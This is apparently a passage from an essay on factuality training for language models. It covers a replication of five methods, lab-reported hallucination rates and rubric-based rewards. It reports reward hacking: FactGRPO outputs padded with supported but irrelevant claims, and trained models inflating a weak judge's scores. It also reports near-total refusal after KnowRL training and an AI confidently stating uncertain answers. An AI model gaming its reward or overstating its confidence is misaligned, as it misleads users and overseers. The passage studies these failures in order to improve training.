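Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each published result under its original conditions. FLAME again improved factuality in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, but it scored only 2.6 points above ordinary post-training on biographies, compared with 5.6 in the original. In both the original and the replication, FLAME's DPO stage slightly lowered the score, so its advantage came from the fine-tuning before that stage and from avoiding the larger loss that ordinary DPO caused. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not replicate. A judge preferred FLAME's answers 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original.

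FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it was trained from. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model without the general-purpose examples used in the original training, the score fell by 2.6 points.

KnowRL's released model became less useful even though its score on SimpleQA rose. Its accuracy went from 2.00% to 5.71%, a larger gain than the published one, but this measure leaves out refusals. The model answered 449 of 500 questions before training and got 9 right, while afterward it refused 93% of them and got 2 right out of the 35 it answered.

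Four runs that trained KnowRL from scratch ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. These runs either used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, or skipped a preparatory fine-tuning stage. In the run that followed the paper on both points, the model refused 0.2% of questions.

FAITH's reinforcement learning stage raised precision by 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 in the equivalent published test. The model almost never refused to answer, although the estimator had marked 17% to 56% of the questions in each set as ones the model didn't know the answer to. FactGRPO raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual requests, compared with published gains of about 20 points on each.

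### The common test

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and scored the resulting models in the same way. They used VeriScore to measure the precision of long answers, once with every claim included and once after a language model had removed the claims that did not address the prompt. They measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about popular misconceptions.

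| Method | Biographies, all claims | Biographies, relevant claims | General requests, all claims | General requests, relevant claims | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
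| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% | 17.0% |

No method significantly beat the original model overall. One exception is FAITH's precision on relevant biography claims, which was significantly higher, but FAITH's biographies averaged three words. It was trained on questions with one- or two-word answers, and it now answers everything that way. On general requests, most of its answers contained no checkable claim, which VeriScore counts as zero. Leaving those answers out would raise its precision from 10% to 78%.

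FactGRPO balances precision and recall on relevant biography claims slightly better than the original model, with an F1@20 of 0.342 against 0.325. The gain is no longer significant if K, the number of supported claims that counts as full recall, is 23 instead of 20. FactGRPO also beat the original model significantly when the checker used the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search. Neither result is strong evidence of an improvement, because the first depends on the choice of K and, for the second, Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported.

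On SimpleQA, FactGRPO made the model guess more. The original Llama declined 81% of the questions and got 15% wrong, while the FactGRPO version declined 41% and got 53% wrong. Nearly all of that change had already happened in the fine-tuning stage. The method was designed for long answers, but a newsroom would probably use one model for both long and short ones.

Across the methods, the reinforcement learning or preference stage changed little beyond what fine-tuning had already changed. This also explains why it hardly mattered whether a method trained on fresh answers or on a fixed set.

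#### Irrelevant claims

In FactGRPO, 36% of the biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim. One contains a disclaimer that the model has no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, followed by an explanation of what garden designers do. It received 0.93 from the factual part of the reward. Another, about Rangi Te Kanawa, shifts to the life of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and received 0.67. Both examples come from an early run without the judge, but adding the judge's 0.1 would not have changed the reward much.

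Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. The loophole exists, but their figures don't show that training made the model use it. For each method that answers at length, 36% to 46% of the biographies contained irrelevant claims, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. When the filter removed these claims from the biographies, the original Llama lost 6.8 points of precision and FactGRPO lost 4.1. On general requests FactGRPO lost more, 15.3 points against 12.7. The drop in GPT-4o's preference in Chen and colleagues' own experiments, where training ran much longer, is better evidence that training exploits the loophole.

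Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for all the models that answer at length. These drops are upper limits, because the filter marked too many claims as irrelevant. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed only 55% of the claims that the filter had marked irrelevant. VeriScore also rejected claims too readily, so its precision figures are probably too low. The researchers confirmed 97% of its acceptances and 65% of its rejections.

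### How far the reproduction reaches

The reproduction's main weakness is its small size. Chen and colleagues trained FactGRPO for about 3,700 steps on 40 powerful graphics processors and updated the whole model. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps on two or three processors and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They got roughly a tenth of the published gain from roughly a tenth of the training, and they say that this run tests the smaller amount of training, not the method. They trained FAITH for only a fifth of one pass through its data. They trained each method once, on an 8-billion-parameter model, so the methods might have ranked differently in a second run.

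A short run doesn't explain the whole difference, because in the original work fine-tuning alone raised precision by about 10 points on both biographies and general requests, before reinforcement learning began. Amatya and colleagues used the same released fine-tuning data and gained nothing on either. The adapter may be the reason, or the different prompts and scoring may be. The original Llama's precision on biographies was 25.9% in one paper and about 35% in the other, and this gap is larger than most of the gains discussed here.

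One weakness of the published gains is that no person checked them. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both training and testing, though with a different language model inside each version, which makes it less likely that the model learned one checker's quirks. They skipped human validation because of its cost, which an earlier estimate put at $4 per answer.

### What the laboratories report

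Larger companies report clear improvements. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported errors measured in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
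| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model got more accurate by saying less. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made almost two thirds fewer incorrect claims than o3 and lost only half a correct claim per answer. The version without reasoning lost almost a whole correct claim per answer compared with GPT-4o, and its incorrect claims fell by less. The chart does not measure relevance, so some of the correct claims may be padding.

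Reasoning models had been getting less factual. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had 10 and 13 points lower precision than the models they were built from, and suggest that training on mathematics and code puts too little emphasis on factual accuracy. On FActScore's biographies, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives rates of 24.2% for o3, 5.6% for GPT-4o and 3.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. By GPT-5, reasoning no longer came with a large loss of factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* gives 5.7% for o3 and 1.0% for GPT-5, so search lowered o3's rate by far more percentage points.

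OpenAI also seems to have succeeded where KnowRL failed, in trading some accuracy for fewer errors. In the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was a few points less accurate than o4-mini but got far fewer questions wrong, because it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

Later figures are harder to use. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% later that day and restored the original figures by the next evening. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, gave "barely any details" of the hallucination test and omitted the number of test items.

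The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. These conversations are harder than average, so OpenAI warns against reading the results as everyday error rates. Comparing models on the same conversations is still informative, though slightly unfair to the older models, because their mistakes helped determine which conversations were included. The results can't be combined with the 2025 chart to show a trend.

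Progress isn't uniform. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, without a search tool, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In July, Anthropic had found a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

These figures don't show which reward, if any, produced the change, because larger models know more and the companies alter many things between releases. The figures do show that error rates can fall a great deal, which the reproduction on a small Llama could not have shown, but they don't prove that any of the five methods works.

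### Can a reward cover the argument?

All five rewards score facts, answers or refusals, and none scores the step from evidence to conclusion. Like factual precision, S/(1 + T) can even lower the score for taking that step, because a checker may reject results that the writer worked out. If it rejected two such claims in the bus lane example, the bare list would earn 3/4 = 0.75 and the sound version 3/6 = 0.50, and the judge's 0.1 is too small to close that gap. In a longer article, two such claims would lower the reward much less, but leaving them out would still earn more.

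Other training signals also do not measure the quality of the argument. REAL teaches a model to abstain when evidence is missing but doesn't score the model's explanation, and rewarding correct final answers did not make citations more faithful.

Rubrics, the question-by-question checklists that GAMUT uses for grading, are more promising as rewards. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long cited reports, a judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) builds its rubrics from a tree of evidence and combines the result with three other scores:

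> rubric score = Σ(weight × criterion score) / Σ weight
>
> reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × search

Suppose the rubric for the bus-lane claim assigns a weight of 1 each to the fall in deaths, the opening date and the comparison with similar cities, and 2 to explaining that the lanes opened too late to have halved deaths. The bare list scores 3/5 = 0.6 and the sound article scores 1. After weighting, the argument accounts for 0.2 of the total reward. The sound article could lose part of that 0.2 on citation quality, because its warrants have no source to cite.

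This works only if the rubric contains the explanation, and models usually write the rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model search the web for evidence before it writes a rubric. What the trained 8B models learned depended on which model wrote the rubrics. GPT-5's rubrics led to the broadest coverage on agent tasks, and Gemini's led to the most even results across kinds of task. A rubric written for coverage may well consist of facts to mention, and an answer that only listed those facts would satisfy it. Published fact-checks would be a better source for rubrics, since each one already includes its argument.

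Rubrics also favor longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI corrects for this in HealthBench Professional, a rubric-based medical test, by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. A similar deduction during training might discourage padding, but it would also penalize sentences that explain.

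Errors by the judge can also undermine training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with two different judges and rescored the answers with a panel of reference judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of criteria before training. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. The model was learning to get higher scores from GPT-4o-mini without improving its answers as much. GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, reduced this problem but didn't prevent it, and it costs far more to run.

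Judging whether a text mentions the opening date is easier than judging whether it explains why the date counts against the claim, because a fluent sentence that puts the date next to the verdict can pass for an explanation. The LLM judge in the QRAFT study rated the use of evidence much more generously than the fact-checkers did. A model trained against such a judge could get most of the reward for arguments that professionals would not accept.
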